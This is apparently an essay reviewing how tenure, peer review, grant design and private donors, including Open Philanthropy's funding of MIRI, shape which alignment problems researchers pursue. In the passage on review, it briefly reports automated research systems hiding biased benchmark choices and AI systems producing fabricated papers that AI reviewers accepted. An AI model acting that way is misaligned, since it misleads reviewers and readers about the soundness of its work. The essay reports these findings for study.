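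The scientists who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but from 2013 on their work was cited less. Scientists who were already successful or belonged to established teams adapted more slowly, which gave lower-status scientists an opening without anyone having to retire. Most scientists changed direction only moderately, although citations per author kept rising with larger changes. Bao and colleagues suggest that larger changes reduced output too much and that institutions made them harder. They limit their conclusions to fast shifts in fields that publish through conferences. That describes machine learning well but may not describe agent foundations.

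The student's best choice therefore depends on what a committee counts. She should continue her experiments if it counts papers, but switch to the topics other researchers are moving to if it counts citations and the field is shifting. Neither criterion gives her a reason to follow her original plan of working on a question that few others are asking.

This matters for the argument between PabloAMC and Skade about whether studying current systems will help with future ones. If future systems are very different, the deep learning case suggests many established alignment researchers will be slow to change, with the most successful among the slowest. The same would apply to senior researchers at institutes, since Bao and colleagues found the pattern among people with established reputations and teams, and institutes have such people too.

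### Before and after the tenure vote

When the student, now an assistant professor, comes up for tenure, the outside experts can cite her experiments and the people who use them. The theorem appears in a paragraph about future plans. If the committee votes yes, she can work on it without risking her job. How many people in her position put off a risky problem until they have tenure?

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*. They followed 12,611 US faculty members in 15 disciplines who won tenure between 2012 and 2015, and compared the five years before tenure with the five years after. Because the same people appear in both periods, the results can't simply reflect what kind of person chooses a university.

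Publication rates rose steeply on the tenure track and typically peaked in the year before tenure. The pattern held whether researchers won tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so age doesn't explain it. Differences in output between researchers also shrank until the year before the tenure vote and then grew again, as one would expect if people with different habits were working toward a similar standard.

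After tenure, professors' average output stayed near its peak, and very few stopped publishing. Output fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, but held up in the other disciplines, which mostly rely on grants and on teams of students and postdocs. Experimental alignment research resembles this second group. A tenured professor with six students running experiments probably can't slow down much, unlike a theorist who works alone.

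Tripodi and colleagues sorted each faculty member's papers into topics by the references they shared. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of faculty took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped at least one. Almost everyone kept at least one old topic. If the imaginary professor follows this pattern, she takes up the theorem and continues the experiments.

Papers after tenure were also more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways, which is how Tripodi and colleagues measured novelty. But a smaller share of them were hits, meaning papers in the top 5 percent by citations for their subfield and year, and the number of hits per year also fell. Tenured researchers' most cited papers tended to come from before the tenure vote, whereas among comparable researchers who weren't on the tenure track, the most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence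 of their papers.

About 5,000 people started a new topic after tenure. Their papers on the new topic were hits more often than their papers on old topics from the same years, but both did worse than their pre-tenure papers on the old topics. Tripodi and colleagues think the old topics may have been running out of good results, which would make switching reasonable even for someone who cared only about citations.

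They warn that the link between tenure and novelty is a correlation. The evidence for an effect on output is stronger, because output changes sharply at tenure but not in several comparison groups, including graduates of similar doctoral programs who moved to Europe or joined US government laboratories. Novelty rises gradually, with no obvious break at the tenure vote, so growing experience could explain some of the increase. The main sample also leaves out anyone who failed to get tenure. Without a comparable figure for researchers who don't have tenure, it's hard to know how many of the two-thirds who took up a new topic would have done so in any five-year period.

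In the earlier formula for how researchers divide their time, tenure helps only if a person's own interests have survived the years of writing publishable papers. These results suggest that an interest in new topics usually does survive, but they are weaker evidence about an interest in slow or unpublishable work. A professor who moves from testing whether chatbots flatter people to testing whether they keep secrets might well count as having taken up a new topic. The study also counted only published papers, so it would miss a professor who had spent five years on a theorem without yet getting a result.

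### Safety topics at universities and companies

If tenure and peer review push researchers toward particular topics, the mix of topics should differ at institutions without tenure. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* allows a rough comparison between universities and companies. It sorts 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six US universities and five companies. Safety and reliability made up 12 percent of the universities' papers on generative AI and 16 percent of the companies', with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions.

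The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. The universities gave much more attention to ethics and bias, and published 53 papers on misinformation, compared with the companies' 8. Both groups wrote little about high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and persuasion, which came up in 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers.

University researchers cover some subjects that companies have commercial reasons to avoid. Tenure alone probably does not explain why so much research tests current models, since companies also do a great deal of this testing and have no tenure committees.

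But these data can't settle the disagreement between universities and institutes, because they don't cover independent institutes. They also miss much of the work in dispute. A paper from the main database entered the sample only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". A paper on MIRI's diamond puzzle or the student's theorem would probably have been left out. An AI model then placed each safety paper in one of eight categories, none of them for conceptual or theoretical work, so the results don't show whether universities produce a lot of such work or none.

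### What review is for

Defenders of peer review can accept much of this and still think that review helps the student. Reviewers may find a mistake in her proof. They will also ask her to state her assumptions, define her terms and explain how her result differs from earlier ones, so that someone in another department can build on it. PabloAMC made the same case for peer review.

The founders of the Alignment Journal criticize existing venues, but they also think that internet forums, which spread ideas very quickly, give deep expert scrutiny only to the most popular posts. Universities give academics little credit for providing that scrutiny. Outsiders, including funders, also have trouble telling which results have survived criticism. A line of research can outlast the people who started it only if people who never met them can trust and use their results.

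But review catches errors only if reviewers look for them. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of papers written by two automated research systems, which could hide problems such as a biased choice of benchmarks. An auditor detected these problems with 53.7 percent accuracy from the manuscripts alone, and with 81.5 percent accuracy when given records of the work behind them. In another experiment, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of papers that other AI systems had fabricated without running any experiments.

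Liu and colleagues worry that cheap papers and cheap reviews will encourage each other. In their model, x is the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, while the rest explore less certain questions. The share of reviews that rely on quick signs of merit, instead of careful checking, is y. The advantages of taking the easier course are:

- For an author: α + βy
- For a reviewer: γ + κx

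Both α and γ are negative, so when everyone else is exploring and checking carefully, authors do better to explore and reviewers do better to check carefully. β is positive because quick reviews favor papers that look familiar and complete. κ is positive because authors who write for acceptance produce more papers, which leaves reviewers less time for each. Writing for acceptance becomes the better choice once y exceeds −α/β, and quick reviewing does once x exceeds −γ/κ.

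An example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. If α = −1, β = 3, γ = −1 and κ = 2, the thresholds are 33 percent for quick reviews and 50 percent for authors writing for acceptance. If 25 percent of reviews are quick and 40 percent of authors write for acceptance, both shares are below their thresholds, so both habits gradually die out.

Now suppose AI makes it easier to produce papers for acceptance, which raises α to −0.5, and makes quick reviewing easier, which raises γ to −0.6. The thresholds fall to 17 and 30 percent. The same community is now above both, and it drifts toward a state where everyone writes for acceptance and nobody checks carefully. An author who goes back to exploring will meet reviewers who don't reward it, and a reviewer who goes back to careful checking will face a huge number of papers.

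In the model, the community can also recover. If paying for careful reviews pushes it back past a threshold, the good habits sustain themselves and the payments can stop. A smaller effort has no lasting effect. Liu and colleagues call this a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast for any conference, and nobody knows whether real conferences are near such a threshold. They also note that automated tools can help with exploration and careful checking. If AI systems could check the student's proof reliably, one of the main disadvantages of long theoretical work would shrink.

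This danger affects anyone whose career depends on conference papers, including institute staff who may want an academic job later. But an institute's director who understands the work can ignore acceptance decisions, while a tenure committee drawn from a whole department usually has to rely on them.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is an attempt to make more alignment problems publishable. Its September 2026 announcement described its scope and named a senior editorial board of eight, with authority over all scholarly decisions. The board includes professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London as well as researchers based outside universities.

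A submission has to make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The claim might be a theorem, an impossibility proof, or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. The editors say they would like more negative results, including failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. They decline benchmark papers without review, and do the same with tests of models that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. The imaginary student's theorem would have a good chance here, and so would an explanation of why it can't work. Her three experimental papers would probably be out of scope.

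The founders also planned to pay reviewers. One proposed scale in the Alignment Journal's April plans offered $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and extra for speed. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An ordinary review of a 60-page proof would cost $1,300 before any speed bonus. That fee might finally get someone to read the whole proof, but the founders recognized that editors watching their budget would prefer short papers. They thought this could be appropriate, since long papers take more of a reviewer's time.

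Reviewers of accepted papers will also write a public summary of each paper's strengths and weaknesses. The summary gives later readers more information than acceptance alone, and it could help a tenure committee whose members know nothing about the subject.

On October 22, 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open for submissions. Around that date, its website listed no published papers and four under review, two of which had no reviewers yet. One of these, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, is close to the student's question because it looks for conditions under which pursuing an imperfect stand-in for human values ends in catastrophe. The organizers had some experience from a smaller project, the Proceedings of ILIAD, a conference journal that published nine workshop papers in its first issue.

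New venues can change a field's standards. ICLR began in 2013 because Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others wanted a conference devoted to deep learning. Bao and colleagues report that it became one of the three leading machine learning conferences within a few years. But by 2013 AlexNet had already beaten the older methods on a public test, which gave skeptics a reason to take up deep learning. Alignment theorists have no comparable success to point to, and it isn't obvious what one would look like.

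Until hiring committees know the journal, a young researcher takes a risk by publishing in it. Authors can't also publish the same work at a conference, although the editors will consider greatly expanded versions of conference papers. For now, a student with one finished theorem may be wise to send it somewhere more familiar.

The journal also depends on donors, much as an independent institute does. Its first year of funding comes from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If these funders withdrew, university researchers who had built their careers on the journal would suffer too. The journal also normally requires submissions to be publicly available as preprints, so it can't help researchers who withhold their work because they consider it too dangerous to publish.

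## How grants select problems

Even if the Alignment Journal publishes her theorem, the imaginary professor still needs a grant to pay a student or anyone else to work on her question.

A funder issues a call for proposals that says what it wants to pay for. A researcher responds with a proposal that sets out the project, the budget and what she expects to finish by when, usually with preliminary results to suggest that the project will work. A panel of researchers scores the proposals, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. A few years later, a funded researcher applies for a renewal, and reviewers look at what she has produced.

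Most of the evidence on how grants affect the choice of problem comes from medicine. The findings probably apply better to experimental alignment work than to agent foundations, because medical researchers need laboratories, while alignment theorists mainly need time.

### Who answers a call

Funders can only choose among the proposals that researchers submit. The Harvard economist Kyle Myers studied which scientists applied when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for research on particular new topics. They mostly answered calls that resembled their earlier work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), similarity's effect on whether scientists applied was about 100 times as large for those in the top percentile of similarity as for those at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants, but mattered much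 less than similarity.

An early draft of Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of topic, takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published version (Myers, 2020) still describes the costs of switching as large, but adds that targeted funding calls seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the expense.

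A call for alignment research will therefore draw most of its applications from people who already do similar work. Professors who test language models can apply with little change to their plans, but a logician would have to change a great deal. The logician might switch for less than $1 million because there is no laboratory to re-equip, though Myers's estimates can't show how much less.

Grant calls also attract less cautious scientists. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) found that scientists with a record of novel work were more likely than others to apply to a leading Swiss funding program. But they got lower ratings and won funding less often, so in that program the filtering happened after they applied.

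### Showing that it will work

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success, and advised him to drop it. He got the grant and spent most of his effort on the third project anyway. Four years later the reviewers congratulated him for ignoring their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

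*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a study of how funding affects scientists' willingness to take risks. Capecchi could take the risk because he had two safer projects to offer the panel and nobody stopped him from moving his effort between projects. He also said that his NIH funding would have ended if he had failed to get good data in time. His account comes from a Nobel lecture, a platform that scientists who took the same risk and failed did not have.

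NIH panels often want a lot of preliminary evidence, and Azoulay and colleagues report that many scientists respond by proposing research that is already well advanced. An established laboratory can use its current grant to prepare its next application, but someone new to a topic has no preliminary evidence to show.

The imaginary professor could produce preliminary results for another experiment in a few weeks by running it on a small model. Preliminary results for her theorem are harder to produce. She might prove a special case, but the panel still wouldn't know whether the general case is true, and she can't honestly promise a proof by the end of year two.

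### How panels treat unfamiliar ideas

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested panel scoring by redesigning a real grant competition at a US medical school. They gathered 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease and recruited 142 researchers to score them from 1 to 10. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

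Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant pairings. Because reviewers and proposals were matched at random, this is strong evidence that expertise itself lowered the scores, perhaps because experts notice more of a proposal's problems.

Very novel proposals also did worse. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. On average, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points below the least novel. Most of this drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. The penalty appeared even though these were seed grants, meant to help researchers get their first results.

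The finding on novelty is less certain than the one on expertise because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the topic, the author's publication record and features of the text, but very novel ideas may still be worse on average.

Both findings suggest that grant review could put alignment research at a disadvantage. A theorem about AI systems that don't exist yet is likely to seem novel to almost any panel. Adding an alignment specialist may not help, since the specialist may judge alignment proposals more severely than the other panelists do. If the same panel also considers subjects on which it has no specialist, proposals in those subjects could have an advantage.

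### A funder that asked for risk

The European Union founded the European Research Council in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research, and told its panels that this was the aim. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) used 10,036 applications from the council's first seven years to test whether the panels acted on this aim.

Each panel, made up of a chair and 12 to 16 other members, handled 100 to 200 applications. In the first round, members scored each applicant on a short proposal and a CV and eliminated nearly 80 percent. Outside experts then reviewed the remaining applicants' full proposals, and the panel funded about half.

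Veugelers and colleagues couldn't see the proposals, so they looked at what the applicants had published in the previous five years. They counted a paper as highly novel if it was in the top 1 percent of its field for citing combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They also noted which applicants had written a paper in the top 1 percent by citations received.

Suppose an applicant with neither kind of paper has a 10 percent chance of funding, which is close to the council's overall success rate. For otherwise similar applicants, the study's estimates imply these chances:

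| Applicant's record | Chance of funding |
|---|---|
| Neither kind of paper | 10% |
| Highly novel paper only | 7% |
| Both kinds of paper | 15% |
| Highly cited paper only | 20% |

A highly cited paper therefore raised an applicant's chances much more than a highly novel one lowered them. The raw success rates showed no strong penalty for novelty, partly because applicants often had both kinds of paper. The penalty was clearest among early-career applicants without a highly cited paper, a group likely to include young alignment theorists.

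A rejection's effect on an applicant's later work may be as important as the rejection itself. Early-career applicants who lost in the second round became less likely to publish highly novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that panels don't reward it. In this way, a funder can influence which problems are chosen even by researchers it doesn't fund.

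But removing the panel doesn't necessarily produce more adventurous research. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) describes a Japanese comparison between competitive grants and block funding that institutions distribute internally. Projects with competitive grants were more novel on average, but this was true only for high-status scientists. For low-status scientists, projects with competitive grants were less novel. Junior researchers may do more novel work with internal money, while famous ones can persuade a panel to take a risk.

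### Lotteries and golden tickets

Grant panels are inconsistent as well as conservative. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of Australian grants that simulated different selections of reviewers. Of 620 funded applications, 59 percent would sometimes have gone unfunded.

If luck already decides many cases near the cutoff, a funder could reasonably decide them by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council does this in one of its schemes, after reviewers have removed the weaker applications. Applicants favor the idea by about two to one. A lottery gives a sound but unusual proposal the same chance as a familiar one, provided reviewers recognize it as sound and let it into the draw.

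A golden ticket lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal scores of 9, 4, 4 and 4, and all give another a 6. The second has the higher average, but the reviewer who gave the 9 could use a golden ticket to fund the first. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has offered golden tickets since 2017. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that agencies try them, and the National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its budget request for fiscal year 2027.

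Funders rarely learn what became of the proposals they rejected, so Wang studied machine learning papers instead. Reviews for the ICLR conference are public, including those of rejected papers, many of which later appear elsewhere. Wang examined 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had had 10 percent more places.

Papers with the highest average reviewer scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers drawn at random.

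This evidence counts against golden tickets, and it comes from a field much closer to alignment than medicine is. But the test is incomplete. A reviewer loses nothing by giving a high score, and someone with only one ticket might use it more carefully. Wang also measured success by citations, which may be slow to accumulate for a conceptual result that only a few people can use. Finally, the reviewers were judging finished papers, whereas a grant panel has to guess whether the work will succeed at all.

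### Time to fail

Capecchi's renewal came after four years, which was just long enough. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, gives its scientists more time and chooses people instead of projects. The scientists stay at their universities and can drop an approach as soon as it looks unpromising. When Azoulay and colleagues studied the institute, it usually appointed scientists for five years and typically renewed them at least once. If it ended an appointment, it kept paying for two more years while the scientist looked for other funding. Veugelers and colleagues note that the term has since grown to seven years.

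Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but needed ordinary grants, mostly from the NIH. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes group before the appointments, then compared how each group's output changed.

The Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by an estimated 39 percent and almost doubled the number in the top 1 percent by citations. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their subject keywords changed more between the two periods, and journals in a wider range of fields cited their work.

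For the first three years, the two groups did about equally well. The Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder that judged them at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit.

The institute was unusually patient for a funder, but it still wanted results within about ten years. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review, when recent achievements made little difference to the outcome. At the second review, achievements mattered, and it ended 28 percent of the remaining appointments. At these rates, about six in ten investigators would pass both reviews.

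It is unclear how much of the difference came from the grant terms. Hughes investigators also had larger budgets, and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The selection committee may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues think such selection can't easily explain the rise in failures, but they don't rule it out.

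The study is encouraging for a professor who has already had a big success and wants to try something harder. It is less informative about the typical alignment theorist, because the institute looked for candidates with a high-impact paper of their own. Nobody knows whether five years of patient funding would do as much for someone who has not yet had a big result.

### Would freer money change the work?

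In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) instead asked professors across the major US research universities to imagine receiving a grant and say how it would change their work. The size and length of the imagined grant were random, which avoids the problem that different researchers win different grants.

Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Professors at every career stage said longer grants would make them worry less about speed. Making a grant 15 to 30 percent longer or larger changed the probability that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

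Myers and Tham also measured how professors trade money against time. They assumed that the value of a grant of A dollars over D years is proportional to

A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

and estimated γ at about 0.8. A 1 percent increase in money is then worth four times as much as a 1 percent increase in time, since 0.8 is four times 0.2. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 to have a grant last another year.

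The preference for money was stronger among people whose research needs a lot of capital. An alignment researcher who trains models would probably share this preference. A theorist might gladly take half the money for twice the time, but US funders rarely offer such grants. Less than 1.5 percent of the grants that Myers and Tham examined ran for more than six years and paid less than $1 million.

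A survey by Fast Grants seems to contradict them. Fast Grants was an emergency program for COVID-19 research, started in 2020 by the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the biologist Patrick Hsu. The organizers asked recipients what they would do if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and 78 percent said they would change their research program "a lot". In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen also quotes the finding that 64 percent said the work in question wouldn't have happened without the grant.

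The survey is weaker evidence, because it covered only people who had received money from the program, its organizers wanted to show that ordinary grants work badly, and respondents could say they would change a lot without having to do it. But Fast Grants asked about all of a scientist's funding, a much larger change than the one Myers and Tham tested, which added one grant to a career that otherwise stayed the same. The biologist Carl Bergstrom gave Nature a similar explanation of the small effects, saying that reasonable changes to a single grant may not do enough to alter scientists' overall incentives.

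Both results could easily be true. A two-year alignment grant may do little to change the research direction of a professor who has four other grants to renew, but a funder that pays for the whole group can expect to change its direction more.

### Alignment money at universities

Coefficient Giving helps fund Carnegie Mellon University's center for Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI). The center describes the recent growth of experiments on real AI systems as an important advance that should inform theory, a view that resembles PabloAMC's. It also warns that working only on current systems could distract researchers from later problems, which is closer to Simon Skade's view.

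People in the field often say that an ordinary panel would reject such work. The studies of novelty make this plausible, but the center's existence isn't evidence for it, because donors sometimes pay for work a government would also have funded. A better test would be to send the same proposals to a donor and an ordinary panel. The center does show that a leading computer science university will house conceptual work on future AI when a donor pays for it. Its freedom will depend on the conditions attached to the money and on how soon it has to ask for more.

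The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shows that a public funder need not work like the NIH. Its first cut removed nearly nine in ten applications, and its staff then helped the remaining applicants improve their plans. A mathematician with an unfamiliar idea could benefit, because the staff know why the idea might matter and can help explain it to reviewers, but they can also steer the research toward what they already believe.

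Some grant programs combine public and private money. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a program on the safety of learning-enabled systems, funded partly by Open Philanthropy. A donor who gives this way can reach professors through the agency but accepts its review process.

### The argument about public funding

Some alignment researchers would rather not have government money. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued online that a community of unpaid hobbyists would do better than one with public funding. He thought the existing, mostly private funding was better than either.

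Wentworth worried more that bad research would bury good research than that good research would go unfunded. He compared this to a folk tale in which a farmer ties a ribbon around the tree where a leprechaun has hidden his gold, then goes to fetch a shovel. The leprechaun has promised not to remove the ribbon, so he ties ribbons around all the other trees in the forest. Wentworth argued that in a field full of poor work, good researchers struggle to find each other, newcomers learn the wrong things, and outsiders who consult an expert will probably get a bad one.

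A critic asked Wentworth to name one kind of alignment research that wouldn't have happened with public funding, and pointed out that his own work would suit a university. Wentworth said this was the wrong question. The critic then offered a simpler theory, that more money and more secure jobs mean more people working on the problem. France has unusually many permanent, publicly funded research posts for its population, and its mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States.

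Another participant objected that mathematics is a special case, because mathematicians can check a proof. The mathematics in an alignment paper may be correct but have nothing to do with real AI systems, and it is much harder to check whether it applies to them. The critic asked in reply why private funders would be any better at telling good alignment research from bad.

The weakest point in Wentworth's case is that if quality is hard to judge, a donor's staff will also make mistakes, and they may all make the same ones. His best reply would be that a few private funders who understand the subject can keep standards high while the field is small, whereas an agency with a large budget has to spend it. But that depends on who chooses the projects. The Alignment Project, for example, has public money and specialist staff, and it turned down more than 90 percent of its applicants.

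The French example has a similar weakness. It is better evidence for secure jobs than for grants, since a permanent post pays mathematicians without requiring them to say what they will prove next. A government could spend the same amount on three-year projects and get very different mathematics.

None of the grant studies tests Wentworth's main claim, because they measure what happens to individual scientists and his claim is about a whole field. They support part of his suspicion of government panels, but they rarely test private funders the same way, so they can't show that donors choose better.

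### The payer and the host

The Hughes study suggests that funding terms may matter more than where researchers work. The Hughes investigators and the NIH-funded scientists worked at similar universities under similar tenure rules, yet their research diverged. Terms like those of the Hughes investigators, rather than those of NIH grants, can also exist outside a university. The Arc Institute, a biomedical institute in Palo Alto, funds its scientists for eight years at a time without tying the money to a project (Fortune, 2023).

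But the host institution still affects who gets good terms. Scientists couldn't apply to be Hughes investigators. Their universities had to nominate them, each for a limited number of places, and candidates had to be tenured or on the tenure track. The institute could ignore the usual panels, but it chose among scientists whom universities had already hired and selected. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), a later version of the European study, also reports that novelty hurt applicants more if they worked at less prestigious institutions.

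The same grant terms can also have different effects depending on the host institution. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants encouraged risk-taking only among professors who already had tenure. Some pressures don't depend on either the funder or the host. Hill and colleagues found in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) that papers in an area new to the researcher did worse across different funding contexts, so a generous funder can't stop readers from ignoring the result.

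If the imaginary professor has tenure and wins five years of unrestricted money, she can spend those years on her theorem. The postdoc she hires with the money can't wait as long for a result, because his next hiring committee will want to see papers.

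## How independent institutes set their agendas, and what donors decide

An independent institute could offer the same postdoc a steady salary and let him stop worrying about hiring committees. The director would decide whether he could work on the theorem, and donors would partly determine how long he could continue. MIRI is the most useful example because the institute and its largest funder both publicly explained many of their decisions.

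### An agenda that nobody had asked for

MIRI has changed its main activity several times. According to MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organization in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence leads to greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, it concentrated on building communities of people interested in existential risk. Mathematical research did not become its main work until 2013.

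MIRI published its first technical agenda, on agent foundations, in 2014. Its researchers wanted to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. They argued that working out some of the theory early would make aligned systems easier to design later (quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*).

One problem on the agenda was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. Someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi might reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a 10 percent chance. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from the axioms. The correct digit must therefore have probability 1 and the others 0.

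In 2016 MIRI researchers found a method called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. Roughly, the prices must not let any trader with limited computing time make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Results like this had no obvious place in the academic system. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then the institute's director, complained that no AI venue seemed to want a paper whose main point was that its authors were less confused than before. He also admitted that his papers for academic journals and conferences did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about.

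### Open Philanthropy's review

MIRI did not have to publish in journals, but its work was still peer reviewed. When Open Philanthropy considered the institute for a grant in 2016, it found the work unusually hard to judge and organized its own review. MIRI submitted five recent results that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisors took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a staff member at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the advisors and staff then met for a full day to compare impressions.

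Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper on automated proof got high marks. Open Philanthropy's impression from the advisors' discussion was that the five results together were about what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

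MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. This could be right, though it was a convenient prediction for a group expecting bad reviews. At Open Philanthropy's request, the sample also favored newer staff, partly because the funder wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. Several people judging the agenda's relevance shared an intuition that safety research works best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning. Someone who doubted this would have scored MIRI's mathematics differently. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

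Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment of MIRI, wanted some variety in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail. Part of the money was a thank-you for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. The amount was similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to recommend for strong academics.

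The funder expected to renew the grant once, but warned that support would probably end in two or three years without a stronger case for the research. That case could rest on more convincing theory, good results on a new machine learning agenda, or some other benefit.

Thirteen months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) attributes the change largely to a very positive review of logical induction by one outstanding machine learning researcher. The eight outside reviewers had not seen that work, because MIRI hadn't yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. By then Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field and was less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

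On balance, the funder was still skeptical after considering its advisors' arguments. The 2017 grant therefore worked much like a golden ticket, since one enthusiast outweighed a doubtful panel.

| Award | Total | Period | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Review of five results |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | One reviewer's praise for logical induction |
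| 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | Combined judgments of the same committee |

Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) grew while the technical reasons it published for them shrank. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) mentions no new technical review and says only that the funder saw the pros and cons much as before. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same explanation a year later. MIRI (2020) put the funder's contribution at $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, or roughly 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets. This was nearly nine times the 2016 figure.

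### The research MIRI kept private

By then, most of the money went to research that few outsiders could see. MIRI (2017) had announced that it would explore new directions alongside agent foundations. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the network in detail, so it is hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation for capable AI, one that people could understand from the start, and its staff wrote software to test their ideas.

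This was a long way from the results on ordinary machine learning that Open Philanthropy had mentioned in 2016 as grounds for renewal.

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Soares explained that an insight into alignment might also help someone build more powerful AI, and that it was hard to tell in advance which insights would. Researchers who worried about this had been avoiding large areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Writing for outsiders also took time, and few outsiders seemed to benefit.

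Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, would get less useful criticism, and would slow down other groups working on the same problems. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. He wrote that MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and that it now seemed workable partly because money had become less of a constraint. Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI a three-year grant the year before, and although it didn't ask for secrecy, the grant probably made the policy easier to adopt.

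The policy didn't cover all of MIRI's work. In 2020 MIRI researchers published new mathematical frameworks for agents and for reasoning about a world too complicated to model. Evan Hubinger, also on staff, published a comparison of 11 proposals for making advanced AI safe, most of them built on the kind of machine learning that MIRI's leaders distrusted. Some staff evidently had a good deal of choice over their research. But the private project was the institute's largest focus, and Soares and Yudkowsky could end it.

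### Two people lose hope

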